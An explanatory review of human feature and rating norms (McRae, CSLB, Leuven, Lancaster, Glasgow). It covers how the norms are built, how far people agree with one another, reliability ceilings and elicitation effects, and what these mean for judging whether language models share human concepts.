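# Human feature norms as a test of whether AI models share human concepts

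## What feature norms are and why models are compared with them

A feature norm is a table of the properties that people list when a researcher gives them the name of an everyday thing. For *dog* the table might include "has fur", "barks" and "has a tail", each with the number of people who listed it. Psychologists have collected these lists since the 1970s, mainly to study how people store knowledge about kinds of things and how that knowledge breaks down after brain damage. Rating norms are similar, but they give average human scores for words on fixed scales, such as how strongly people connect a word with smell. Researchers now also use both kinds of norm to judge whether an AI model's concepts match human ones, either by asking the model the same questions or by looking inside it for the same properties. A concept here is whatever a person or a model knows or represents about a kind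 of thing, such as dogs or justice.

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, compared eight language models with human raters. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and several small open models from Meta, Google and others. The questions came from two large rating norms. The Glasgow norms cover seven qualities of a word, including how pleasant, exciting and concrete it is. The Lancaster norms record how far people experience a thing through each of the senses. Each model got the same question as the human raters, plus an instruction to reply with a number only, and the team correlated its numbers with the human averages. The models generally matched people better on the Glasgow scales, and even the best model, GPT-4o, did much worse on the Lancaster scales. Conde and colleagues concluded that language models may fall short on the sensory side of word meaning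 because they lack bodily experience.

The word *lemon* shows why such scores are not enough to establish that conclusion. People gave it an average of 4.45 out of 5 for taste, while Google's Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01. GPT-4o gave it 4.49 and has never tasted a lemon either, so the lack of a body cannot be the whole reason for Gemma's answer. Models that take images as well as text did no better on the vision scale than text-only models, which also fits poorly with that explanation. The choice of statistic matters too. Most words have little to do with taste or smell, so human scores on those scales cluster near zero. On those scales, the Pearson correlation, which gives extra weight to the few extreme words, was considerably higher than the Spearman correlation, which compares rank order across all the words. All eight models date from 2024, so their scores should not be taken to describe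 current systems. But the inference from scores to concepts is the same for newer models, and it needs checking whatever the scores are.

### Why it matters whether concepts match

Research on AI alignment is mostly about how to make systems act on human values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that a system must first share people's concepts before it can follow their values. In their example, a child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short wide glass and a tall thin one, and believes that the tall glass holds more. The child and an adult may both want to split the juice fairly, but they will disagree about what a fair split is because the adult has a concept of volume and the child does not.

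Rane and colleagues also describe more serious mismatches in machines. One image classifier had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian who was crossing outside a crosswalk, and they attribute the death to the system having no concept of crossing a street outside one. Because "wolf" and "pedestrian" are ordinary English words, people could not tell from the labels that the systems' concepts differed from their own.

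Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had already given the argument a mathematical form. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and works out what that person values. Call the person's values, expressed as a reward function, R, and the observed path ζ. The observer applies Bayes' rule:

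P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

To compute the first term on the right, the standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct picture T of where each action leads. Rane and colleagues drop that assumption. People simplify, so the person may be planning with a reduced picture T̃, and the observer should infer the two together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

Suppose Alice wants coffee. She would much rather go to a bakery in a closed courtyard than to a fast-food place. She could reach the bakery by walking through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows every route concludes that she prefers fast food.

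The paper also gives an upper limit on how much an observer can lose on the real task by ignoring T̃. The limit is the largest possible reward, times the largest mismatch between T and T̃, times γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The last factor is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, so when the distant future counts for a lot, the limit allows a very large loss even if the mismatch is small.

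An upper limit only shows that a large error is possible, so the team also simulated walkers in small grid mazes, where some walkers did not notice gaps in the walls. In the hard case, the walker reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because in the other two the only route was through a gap. The standard observer concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred the other goal. The observer that inferred R and T̃ together got the preference right. A hundred people watched the same paths, and their judgements were much closer to the second observer's.

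Alice arguably lacks a fact about a door rather than a concept. The formal work therefore supports the broad claim that an observer needs the person's own view of the situation more directly than the narrower claim that a model's concept of a wolf must match the average person's. The link to norms comes from the 2024 paper, which proposes that cognitive scientists could establish what adults have in mind when they hear "apple". Most might think of a red, sweet one, and a large minority of a Granny Smith. Developers could then hold machines to that standard. A feature norm looks like an existing record of this kind for hundreds of concepts.

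### How a norm is made

*The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure from start to finish. A team first chooses the concepts, and this choice affects the result. In the best-known earlier set of norms, *dandelion* was the only flower, so "is a flower" looked like a property unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added buttercup, daisy, sunflower and pansy, and tried to include at least one closely related concept for every other concept too.

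In property listing, people write down the properties of a named or pictured thing. The CSLB participants worked online at home. They saw a word such as *zebra*, picked a linking word from a menu ("is", "has", "does", "made of", or dots for anything else) and completed the phrase. They were asked to list at least five properties per concept, and each session covered thirty concepts in about an hour. Thirty people saw each concept.

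Thirty people word the same thought in many ways, so the team had to merge wordings. Software removed adverbs such as "really" and "very", reduced words to their stems, and split compound answers, so "has a long neck" became both "has a long neck" and "has a neck". The researchers did the rest by hand. They removed fragments that the splitting had produced, such as "does lay" for a turtle, and merged synonyms. To decide whether wordings were synonyms, they checked whether different people had used them. "Made of cloth", "made of fabric" and "made of material" came from different people, so the team took all three to express one property. Finally, they made the wording uniform across concepts, changing "lives in packs" to "lives in groups", and used a statistical method to find further pairs, such as "is absorbent" and "does absorb", that applied to similar sets of concepts.

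Each of these choices is open to dispute. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, object that the menus push people into unnatural answers, such as "does make choice" for *menu*, and that the splitting rules produce redundant properties, so that a giraffe's neck counts twice. In *Eliciting semantic properties*, the introduction to a journal issue on the method, Chaigneau, Canessa and colleagues (2020), including Devereux himself, observe that researchers rely on an implicit consensus about how to run such studies and seldom discuss how each decision affects the results.

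After merging, the team drops rare properties. The number of participants who listed a property for a concept is its production frequency, and a norm keeps only properties that reach a cutoff, to separate shared knowledge from one person's passing thought. In the raw counts for *turtle*, before the merging by hand, 23 people wrote that it has a shell, 18 that it swims, 8 that it is green, and 5 that it has four legs. Four mentioned flippers, three a beak, and one that it is cold-blooded. A cutoff of five removes the flippers and the beak, while a cutoff of two keeps both. Either cutoff leaves out that turtles are cold-blooded. Researchers usually also set aside properties that only name a larger category, such as "is a reptile", because most theories do not count them as true features.

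Some teams add a last step called feature verification, in which judges decide whether each property that people listed is true of each concept. Without this step, an empty cell can mean either that the property is false or that too few people mentioned it. People leave out much of what they know when they list properties.

### The main norms

Most comparisons with models use one of a few tables of norms. Ken McRae and colleagues published the most widely used one in 2005. They gave participants paper booklets with 20 to 24 nouns each and ten blank lines per noun. According to Antal and de Almeida, they gathered the lists in three phases at different institutions. The CSLB norms, by Devereux and colleagues, extend that work to British English. They keep 490 of McRae's concepts and drop those that Britons would hardly know, such as *chickadee* and *caribou*. One stated aim was to help computational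 linguists, whose programs extract properties from large bodies of text. Devereux and colleagues wrote that human norms are a useful "ground truth" for checking such programs. They also noted that a program could be marked wrong for extracting "lives in sea" where the norm has "found in ocean", so they published all the wordings behind each property.

The Leuven norms, which Simon De Deyne and colleagues published in 2008, cover Dutch. They are particularly useful for testing models because four raters judged whether the properties apply to the concepts. A model's "yes" can therefore be compared with a human "yes" or "no", even when nobody listed that property for the concept. Antal and de Almeida tried to address a different weakness, the small number of people behind each concept. They showed line drawings of 260 objects to a hundred people, who each gave three properties for every object.

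In rating norms, people rate words on a fixed set of attributes instead of listing properties. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) argue in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation* that wings and feathers, supposedly components of the concept *bird*, are themselves complex concepts with their own properties, and that this regress has no obvious end. They add that there is no brain system for feathers. They therefore chose about 65 attributes for which there is evidence of distinguishable processing in the brain. People rate how far a word names, for instance, something "having a characteristic or defining taste", something with a fixed location, as on a map, or someone or something that makes them feel afraid. Because the attributes cover time, cause, social life and emotion as well as the senses, they can also describe abstract words, for which "has" and "is made of"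 are of little use.

The Lancaster and Glasgow norms cover fewer properties but far more words. The Lancaster raters scored words on six senses, including the inner sense of the body, and on five parts of the body that people use to act. The seven Glasgow scales are arousal, valence (how pleasant a word is), dominance, concreteness, imageability, familiarity and association with a gender. In all three rating norms, every word has a score for every property, so there are no blanks to interpret. However, the researchers, not the participants, decide which properties to include.

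| Norm | Size and sample | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|
| McRae (2005) | 541 concepts; about 725 people, 30 per concept | How many people listed the property, if at least five did |
| CSLB (2013) | 638 concepts; 123 people, 30 per concept | How many people listed the property, if at least two did |
| Leuven (2008) | 295 concepts; four raters for verification | Whether raters judged that the property applies |
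| Binder and colleagues | A large set of nouns, verbs and adjectives | Average rating on each of about 65 attributes |
| Lancaster (2020) | 39,707 words | Average rating from 0 to 5 on six senses and five body parts |
| Glasgow (2019) | 5,553 words | Average rating on seven scales |

### From a table of properties to similarities

Once the lists are organized, they form a concept-feature matrix, with one row per concept and one column per property. A toy version with three animals and five properties shows how it works. A 1 means that people listed the property for that animal, and a 0 means that they did not.

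| | has feathers | flies | lays eggs | swims | has scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| salmon | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a list of numbers, and a list of numbers can be treated as an arrow in space. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. To compute it, multiply the two rows entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

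cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Because no entries are negative, cosine similarity runs from 0, when two concepts share no properties, to 1, when their rows are proportional. Each of the three animals has three properties, so each row is a vector of length √3 and the denominator is √3 × √3 = 3. Robin and penguin share feathers and eggs, so their similarity is 2/3. Penguin and salmon share eggs and swimming, so theirs is also 2/3. Robin and salmon share only eggs, so theirs is 1/3.

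By this table, a penguin is as similar to a salmon as it is to a robin. Every entry is true, but the result is odd because of which properties the table includes. Adding a column for "has a beak", with a 1 for each bird, raises the similarity between robin and penguin to 3/4 and lowers the similarity between penguin and salmon to about 0.58.

Real norms usually put production frequencies in the cells, and these can change the result further. Suppose that 20 people list feathers for the robin, 20 list flying and 5 list eggs. For the penguin, 20 list swimming, 5 feathers and 5 eggs, and for the salmon, 20 list swimming, 10 scales and 5 eggs. With these invented counts, the similarity of robin and penguin falls from 0.67 to 0.21, and that of penguin and salmon rises to 0.87. The similarities change because more people mention swimming than feathers for the penguin, even though their beliefs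 about penguins are the same. Devereux and colleagues compute similarity from production frequencies, as McRae's team did earlier, and Chaigneau and colleagues remark that the cosine became the standard measure without much scrutiny.

The similarity structure of a set of concepts is the pattern of all such pairwise values within it. This structure is useful for comparing people with machines because a model's internal numbers for *robin*, *penguin* and *salmon* also yield three cosines, which researchers can compare with the human ones even if none of the model's numbers stands for feathers or eggs.

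### Three inferences behind a verdict

A researcher who reports that a model does or does not share human concepts has made three inferences. The first is from the norm to people's concepts. The second is from the model's answers or internal numbers to the model's concepts. The third is from a match between the two sets of data to the claim that people and the model have the same concepts. The first two depend on what psychologists call construct validity, which is whether a measurement measures what it is named after. For example, a bathroom scale's accurate readings would lack construct validity if someone labelled them "fitness".

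Inferring people's concepts from lists like those for turtle requires an argument, because what people write depends on what comes to mind and is easy to put into words. The published lists also depend on how many people must name a feature for it to be kept, a cutoff that one team set at five and another at two. McRae's team did not treat their table as an exact record of what people represent. They claimed only that people draw on their concepts when they write the lists, which leaves open how much of a concept the lists capture.

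A model's measured closeness to people can depend on how researchers read its answers. For every word, Conde and colleagues recorded both the number to which each model gave the highest probability and the average of all the numbers on the scale, weighted by the model's probabilities. The average generally agreed better with people. Both readings came from the same model and the same question, so whatever concepts the model had were the same for both. Studies that use a model's internal numbers instead of its answers also have to choose which numbers to take and how to read them.

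A model can match people on a test without sharing their concepts, even when the measurements of both are sound. If every wolf in a test set stands in snow, a classifier that responds to snow will agree with people on every wolf. Rane and colleagues want concept alignment and think that researchers can measure it, but they write that similar internal patterns are clues and do not guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way. They say much the same about fluent language, using an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three.

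Concluding that a model doesn't match people depends on the same inferences. When Gemma-2-9B rates a lemon as having no taste, the cause may be what the model represents about lemons or how it turned the question into a digit. For words less clear-cut than *lemon*, the mismatch may also come from the human average, which can hide wide disagreement among raters.

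## How far people agree with one another

Two people who list the properties of a dog rarely write the same things. Teams that compile norms usually treat such differences as measurement error and remove them with a cutoff, but Chaigneau, Canessa and colleagues (2017) measured them in *The role of variability in the property listing task*. The size of the differences matters for any comparison with a model, because the "human answer" is a summary of many people, and some summaries describe those people badly.

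### The chance that two lists share a property

Chaigneau and colleagues measure agreement as the chance that a property picked at random from one person's list also appears on another randomly picked person's list. They call this the probability of true agreement. It equals 1 if everyone writes the same list and 0 if no two people list the same property.

In one worked example, people know only three properties of a dog: it is a pet, it has four legs and it is hairy. Each person lists two of the three, and the three possible lists are equally common. Drawing one list for each of two people gives nine equally likely pairs. In three of those pairs the lists are identical and share two properties, and in the other six they share one, which makes 12 matches in total. The first person lists two properties in each of the nine pairs, so there are 18 chances to match, and the probability of true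 agreement is 12/18, or 2/3.

There is a shorter way to get the same number. Let s be the length of a list, k the number of different properties that the whole group produces, and q₁ to qₖ the share of people who list each one. Two people both list property i with probability qᵢ², so

p = (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₖ²) / s

For the dog, each q is 2/3, so p is again 2/3. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that agreement can't fall below s/k, and the formula shows why. The shares always add up to s, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Each share is then s/k, and so is p. Agreement rises when some properties are more popular than others. If everyone wrote "has four legs", and half the people added "is a pet" while the other half added "is hairy", s and k would be the same as before but p would be 3/4.

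The team computed the measure for all 638 concepts in the CSLB norms. The average list had 6.9 properties, and the average concept had 33 different properties across its thirty participants, which puts the lower bound at about 0.21. The measure averaged 0.33 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.56, so a property on one person's list had, on average, a one-in-three chance of being on another's. These figures overstate agreement, because the CSLB team had dropped every property that only one person mentioned.

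Agreement was almost unrelated to list length (a correlation of 0.09) but was lower for concepts with more different properties (−0.57). People who write more add some properties that others also list and some that nobody else does, and the two effects nearly cancel. Concepts with common names, measured by word frequency in BBC subtitles, got longer lists but no more agreement. Canessa, Chaigneau and Moreno (2022), in *Using agreement probability to study differences in types of concepts and conceptualizers*, found that people agree more on concrete concepts than on abstract ones. They suggest that seeing and handling the same objects makes people's descriptions more alike. If so, agreement will tend to be lower for concepts such as fairness, which matter a good deal for alignment.

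### What a sample misses and what a cutoff removes

If two lists share only about a third of their properties, a thirty-first participant may well mention something new. Ecologists have a similar problem when they trap animals in a forest and want to know how many species live there, including those they didn't catch. *How to carry out conceptual properties norming studies as parameter estimation studies* (Canessa, 2020) applies their methods to norms. It argues that every number in a norm is an estimate of an unknown value for the whole population, and that researchers have usually overlooked the uncertainty in those estimates.

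The ecologists' trick is to look at the rarest catches. If a sample contains many species that turned up once and few that turned up twice, there are probably many more that did not turn up at all. For property lists, let T be the number of participants, S the number of different properties, Q₁ the number of properties that exactly one person listed, and Q₂ the number that exactly two people listed. An estimator called Chao2 then puts the full number of properties at

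S + ((T − 1)/T) · Q₁² / (2Q₂)

In an invented example, thirty people write nine properties each. Their 270 entries include 60 different properties, of which 27 occur once and 9 occur twice. The Chao2 estimate of the total is 60 + (29/30) · 729/18, or about 99, which suggests that the sample is missing about 39 properties that people could have listed. Lagos, Chaigneau and colleagues (2026), in *You Cannot Just Count*, tested this approach in simulations based on property lists in three languages. Chao2, and especially a version that corrects for bias, was more accurate than counting the properties in the sample.

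Coverage is the share of all listable properties that a sample has caught. *Multiple Data Analysis Tools for Property Listing Tasks* (Moreno and Heredia, 2024), the manual for a software package, uses the term in two senses. One is the plain share of properties, which in the invented case is 60 out of 99, or 61%. The other weights each property by how likely people are to list it. According to the documentation for *coverage*, a software function for ecologists, the simplest estimate of this weighted coverage is 1 minus the number of one-off cases divided by the sample size, which here is 1 − 27/270, or 90%. The sample therefore contains most of what people would usually say about the concept but is missing more than a third of the properties that somebody would list. A researcher who treats an empty cell in the table as evidence about people's concepts needs the lower figure, 61%.

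Thirty people may list nearly all the features a population would give for one concept but miss a large part of those it would give for another. Canessa, Chaigneau and colleagues (2023), in *CPNCoverageAnalysis*, therefore recommend aiming for equal coverage across concepts instead of the usual equal number of participants.

Cutoffs then remove many of the properties that the sample did include. Suppose that, of the 60 properties, another five occur three times and four occur four times, which leaves fifteen that at least five people listed. A cutoff of two, as in the CSLB norms, keeps 33 of the 60 properties and 90% of the entries. McRae's cutoff of five keeps 15 properties and 72% of the entries. Chaigneau and colleagues found that the properties that tend not to recur across people's lists are mostly distinctive, meaning that they apply to few concepts. A strict cutoff is therefore more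 likely to remove what sets a concept apart from its neighbours than what it shares with them, which tends to make related concepts look more alike than they would in the original lists.

Chance also plays a large part in which properties meet the cutoff for inclusion. If 10% of a population would list a property, and people write their lists independently, there is an 18% chance that at least five of thirty participants list it and an 82% chance that at least two do. A property that 20% of people would list still misses a cutoff of five about a quarter of the time. If exactly 20% would list the same property for *turtle* and for *tortoise*, there is a 38% chance that a table with this cutoff will show it for only one of them. A model that treats the two animals alike on this property would then get one of those cells wrong, even though the population treats them alike too.

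### When everyone answers the same questions

When people list different features for the same concept, they may disagree about it or may just have mentioned different things. To find out which, a researcher has to ask everyone the same questions. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, using ten animals and ten American politicians.

In their first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States each got one target animal, such as *finch*, and saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, they chose the animal more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree. Every pair came up twice, so the team could check whether people made the same choice both times.

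People who were asked the same question twice gave the same answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts, and they conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these figures can't be simple rates of matching answers. If a question offers a whale and a penguin, and a share p of people choose the whale while the rest choose the penguin, two random people match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. Averages near 33% must therefore measure something else, so the 50% can't safely be compared directly with the 88%.

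The main analysis estimates how many groups of people are needed to explain the answers, given how consistent individuals are, and does not use the 50% figure. It uses a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which assigns people to groups one at a time, like guests being seated in a restaurant with unlimited tables. When n people already have seats, the next person joins an existing table of size m with probability m/(n + 1) and starts a new table with probability 1/(n + 1). This rule favours a few large groups. The model also assumes that members of a group answer alike, which favours splitting people who answer differently into smaller groups. The program searches for groupings that balance the two.

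The program needs a definition of "alike", because without one it could explain every accidental keypress by adding a new group. The team assumed that each group has its own probability of giving each answer to each question, and drew these probabilities from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Two members of the same group then give the same answer to a question with probability (α + 1)/(2α + 1). Setting α to 0.16 makes this 0.88, which is how often people matched their own earlier answers. Roughly speaking, two people count as having the same variant of a concept if they agree with each other as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answers.

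For the second experiment, the team asked 16 people to list adjectives for the animals or the politicians, and kept 105 adjectives for each domain. Another 1,000 people then answered yes or no to whether each adjective applied to two animals or two politicians. Each person went through the questions twice, giving 420 answers in total, and gave the same answer both times in 86% of cases. The team found similar numbers of variants in the two experiments.

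| | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants per word, from similarity choices | 5 to 13 | 9 to 19 |
| Variants per word, from yes-or-no questions | 6 to 11 | 6 to 16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant (similarity choices) | 14% to 70% | 13% to 33% |

Marti and colleagues estimated the number of variants in the whole population using a species estimator of the same family as Chao2, with variants in place of species. The estimates were up to 50 variants per word in the first experiment and up to 66 in the second. The researchers concluded that at least ten to thirty variants exist for even common nouns. For the animals, that conclusion depends partly on the extrapolation, because the counts within the sample were mostly lower. The finding that there is more than one variant is much firmer, because the probability that the whole population has a single variant was close to zero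 for every word.

People were largely unaware of this variety. Participants guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with their answer, whether the actual share was close to zero or as high as 80%. Their guesses rose only for questions on which nearly everyone did agree. Researchers who build norms may misjudge agreement in the same way when they merge wordings or decide which answers are sensible.

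### Do variants amount to different concepts?

The number of variants depends on the method as well as the people. Suppose everyone knows that penguins are birds and that they swim, but people differ by small degrees in how much weight they give each fact when judging similarity. There would be no distinct groups, yet the program would still sort people into several groups. With more questions it could divide them more finely, and Marti and colleagues expect that a larger experiment would find more variants. It is safer to read "ten to thirty" as the number of answer patterns this test could distinguish than as the number of separate meanings of "penguin".

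Agreement also depends on which features people are asked about. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful. The second experiment used only adjectives, and people would disagree more about "graceful" or "majestic" than about "has flippers". Marti and colleagues also concede that when people disagree about whether a politician is interesting, they may differ over what the word means rather than over the politician. The large norms contain many plainer properties, on which people probably agree more.

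Other disagreements seem to come from missing information. Celeste Kidd, the senior author, told Scientific American, in *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one. Many philosophers would not call this a difference in concepts, because of a principle that the psychologist James Hampton describes. Two people's beliefs about penguins can conflict only if they are about the same thing, which requires the two people to share the concept. Hampton adds that how far this works in practice is much debated.

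Under a broad definition of a concept, a disagreement about the weight of penguins counts as a difference in concepts, but under Hampton's principle it does not. A researcher can use either definition but has to apply it to people and models alike. If a model's odd answer about penguins shows that it lacks the human concept, then a person who gives the same answer lacks it too.

### Different criteria for the same category

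People can also disagree about what belongs to a category. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) call this disagreement vagueness when people use the same criterion but set different cutoffs for membership, and ambiguity when they use different criteria.

One example is whether hiking and darts are sports. If everyone judges by physical effort, strict people will accept neither, others will accept only hiking, and lenient people will accept both. Nobody will accept only darts. If some people judge by rules and competition instead, they will accept darts and reject hiking. A consistent reversal in the order of the items therefore suggests that people are using two criteria.

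Verheyen and Storms looked for such reversals in the answers of 250 first-year psychology students at the University of Leuven. For each of eight categories, the students decided which of 24 items belonged. The statistical model sorts the students into groups, estimates an order of the items for each group, and gives each student a personal cutoff along that order. Because adding groups always improves the fit, they used a criterion that penalises each additional group.

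One group was enough for fruits, vegetables and furniture, so the students apparently disagreed only about where each category's boundary lies. Fish, insects, sports and tools needed two groups, and sciences needed three. Sports divided the students 51% to 49% and tools 54% to 46%. The smallest group, for fish, had 52 members. The larger fish group thought whales were more likely than oysters to be fish, and the smaller group thought the opposite.

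To identify the criteria, the team had other students list attributes that matter for each category and judge which items have them. In every category with several groups, all the groups gave weight to the same main bundle of attributes but differed over one or more of the other bundles. They also ordered the items fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.73 for fish and 0.91 for sports. This is about what one would expect, since people talk about sports every day without much confusion. All the participants studied the same subject at one university, so any differences between languages and cultures would add to the differences found here.

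The categories that divided people into groups are hard to represent with a single norm. Many students in one group called darts a sport, while many in the other did not. When Verheyen and Storms fitted a model that treated everyone as one group, its predictions for darts, chess, billiards and hiking fell between the two groups' answers and described neither group. An ordinary average has the same problem.

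### Why averages are reliable anyway

Given this much variety, it may seem odd that norms are reliable, in the sense that a second sample of people gives nearly the same table. The reason is that averaging removes whatever differs from person to person. Imagine that people rate a few hundred words for how strongly they evoke a smell, and that the ratings of any two people have a correlation of r. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between the average of n people and the average of n other people:

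rₙ = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With r = 0.3 and n = 30, the formula gives 9/9.7, or about 0.93. It comes from splitting each person's ratings into a part that everyone shares, with variance r, and a personal part, with variance 1 − r. Averaging over n people leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the variance of the personal part to (1 − r)/n. The formula is the shared variance divided by the total, or r/(r + (1 − r)/n).

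By the same reasoning, the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of n others is the square root of r · rₙ, which is much lower.

| Correlation between two people | Averages of 10 people | Averages of 30 people | Averages of 100 people | One person and the average of 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

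In the first row, people's answers have almost nothing in common, yet the average from a hundred people would still correlate at 0.92 with the average from another hundred. The formula counts both careless answers and settled personal views in the personal part, and averaging removes both. Marti and colleagues found that people repeat most of their own answers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain everything that averaging removes.

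Researchers use reliability to set a human ceiling, which is how well one sample of people predicts another, and treat it as the best score to expect from a model. A team with thirty raters will often split them into two halves, correlate the halves' average ratings, and use the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the correlation between two full samples of thirty. If individual raters correlate with each other at r = 0.3, the halves correlate at 0.87 and the ceiling is 0.93. The ceiling is below 1 because no model should be expected to predict the accidents of one particular sample. A model can still score slightly above the ceiling. If it gave the exact population average for every word, it would reach the square root of 0.93, or 0.96, because only the human sample would then contain sampling error.

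Suppose that a model scores 0.75 against the thirty-person average, where the ceiling is 0.93 and a typical person would score 0.53. The model is closer to the average than most of the people who produced it, though a paper that compared it only with the ceiling might report that it fails to capture human ratings. Whether this makes the model more or less human depends on the researcher's question. The ceiling is the right comparison if the question is whether the model can stand in for the group's average. To find out whether the model differs from people more than they differ from one another, the researcher needs to compare it with individuals, and the ceiling adds no information about them beyond what r already gives.

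A high ceiling, meaning close agreement between the averages of two samples, doesn't rule out subgroups. Leuven students split about evenly over whether darts is a sport, so any two large samples will give nearly identical averages, with darts near the middle. A model that firmly calls darts a sport will lose points even though about half of the students agree with it, while a model that gives darts a middling rating will score well even though few students might share its view. To detect this, researchers need each person's answers. They can then compute how well each person predicts the average of the others, see where the model falls in that range, and check whether it resembles one subgroup more than another. This is possible with the CSLB norms, which include each participant's list, but not with a table that contains only averages or production frequencies.

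## Experiments that change how properties are elicited

Several teams have varied how they ask for properties to test whether people keep a fixed list for each concept and copy it out. If people did, the way a researcher asked would matter little. Some teams add a word to the concept's name, some ask about "my family" instead of families in general, and some show a picture instead of a word. Such changes can affect both the properties people list and the similarities that researchers compute from the lists, though a large effect on the lists may leave the similarities mostly intact.

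### Wording that brings hidden parts into view

In *Perceptual simulation in conceptual combination*, Wu and Barsalou (2009) investigated where listed properties come from by varying which parts of an object would be visible. The inside of a watermelon is normally hidden, for example, but the phrase "half watermelon" suggests a cut surface with red flesh and seeds. In three experiments, people were given nouns or noun phrases for objects and named the objects' properties. They mentioned parts that would be visible more often than parts that would be hidden. Half a watermelon contains nothing that a whole one lacks, so people who were simply reporting what they know about watermelons would have no reason to change their answers. Wu and Barsalou propose that people imagine the object and describe what they see.

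To test this, they asked some participants to describe a mental image and others to give word associations, while a neutral group did the ordinary task. The neutral group produced the same mix of properties as the imagery group and a different mix from the word-association group. People also said a lot about the settings in which objects occur, although the cue named only the object. The experiments ruled out the simpler explanations that the effect depends on memories of familiar things, such as the half watermelons people have seen in shops, or that words like "half" trigger a learned rule to mention insides.

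The evidence for imagery is indirect, because two groups can list the same properties through different mental processes. Someone might mention seeds because they seem relevant to "half watermelon", without picturing anything. Either way, adding the word "half" changes the properties people list, even though their knowledge of watermelons stays the same.

Wording also affects how easily people judge properties that a researcher supplies. *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination* (1992) reports that people verified "white" more easily than "round" for "peeled apples", even when the words appeared extremely briefly. If people first recalled what they know about apples and then worked out the effect of peeling, "round" should have been easier, because apples in general are round but are white only once peeled.

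### Early and late answers

The order in which people list properties also suggests where those properties come from. *Property generation reflects word association and situated simulation* (Santos et al., 2011) found in two experiments that properties linguistically related to the cue word tended to come early, while later ones tended to describe objects and situations. For *bee*, "honey" might come first because of the word "honeybee", and flowers in a summer garden might come later. Santos and colleagues concluded that property listing draws on at least two systems, one for word forms and one for imagined situations, and that the first starts sooner. A companion brain-imaging experiment supported this conclusion, finding that early properties originated in language areas and later ones in areas involved in imagining situations.

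This result can be reconciled with Wu and Barsalou's finding that ordinary property listing looks unlike word association if word association supplies mainly the first few answers, since a long list would then consist mostly of later answers. A linguistic relation also doesn't prove that an answer is only a word association. A person who writes "honey" for "bee" may be thinking of the fact that bees make honey.

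If the account is right, the length of a feature list affects its content. Antal and de Almeida asked for three features and told people to use the first word that came to mind, so they probably collected a larger share of early answers than McRae's team, whose booklets had ten blank lines per noun. This matters for language models because they learn from text and so might do best on the early, word-based answers.

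### Families in general and "my family"

Tanguay, Thériault and colleagues (2026), in *The Properties of Personal Semantics*, varied the point of view from which people listed properties. They used 24 everyday concepts, such as *family*, *bedroom*, *boss* and *birthday*. In their first study, half of the 240 participants listed what each word means for people in general. The other half saw phrases such as "my family" or "my boss" and listed what these mean for them personally. Each participant was given six concepts and had up to two minutes for each.

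The personal lists had about 1.30 times as many features as the general lists when software counted words, but 1.11 times as many when two people counted separate pieces of information by hand. The examples in the instructions may have contributed to the difference. For *bookstore*, the personal example contained 33 features by the software's count, and the general one contained 19. In a second study, 124 people did both tasks, with different concepts for each, and the team made all the examples 56 features long. The ratio, again by software, was 1.17. General lists had grown from about 15 features per concept to 20, and personal lists from 20 to 23. The longer examples may have encouraged people to write more, although the study's design had also changed in other ways.

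Tanguay and colleagues describe the overlap between the general and personal lists as about 46%. This figure is an average cosine similarity of about 0.46 between the word frequencies in the two lists for the same concept, not the percentage of properties that appeared in both. A realistic score to compare it with is about 0.6 rather than 1. When the team split people who had received the same instruction into two groups of thirteen, the similarity between the groups was only 0.61 for general lists and 0.62 for personal ones. Changing the instruction lowered the similarity by about 0.15 from that level.

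With these figures it is possible to correct roughly for the small groups. Chance differences between people add to the length of each list's vector but, on average, add nothing to the overlap between two groups. They therefore lower the similarity by about the same factor whether or not the groups had the same instruction, and division removes that factor:

0.46 / √(0.61 × 0.62) ≈ 0.75

With very large groups, similarity would then be about 0.75 between the two instructions and nearly 1 within each. The 0.75 may be too high, because the software kept words such as "of" and "be", which appear in almost any list.

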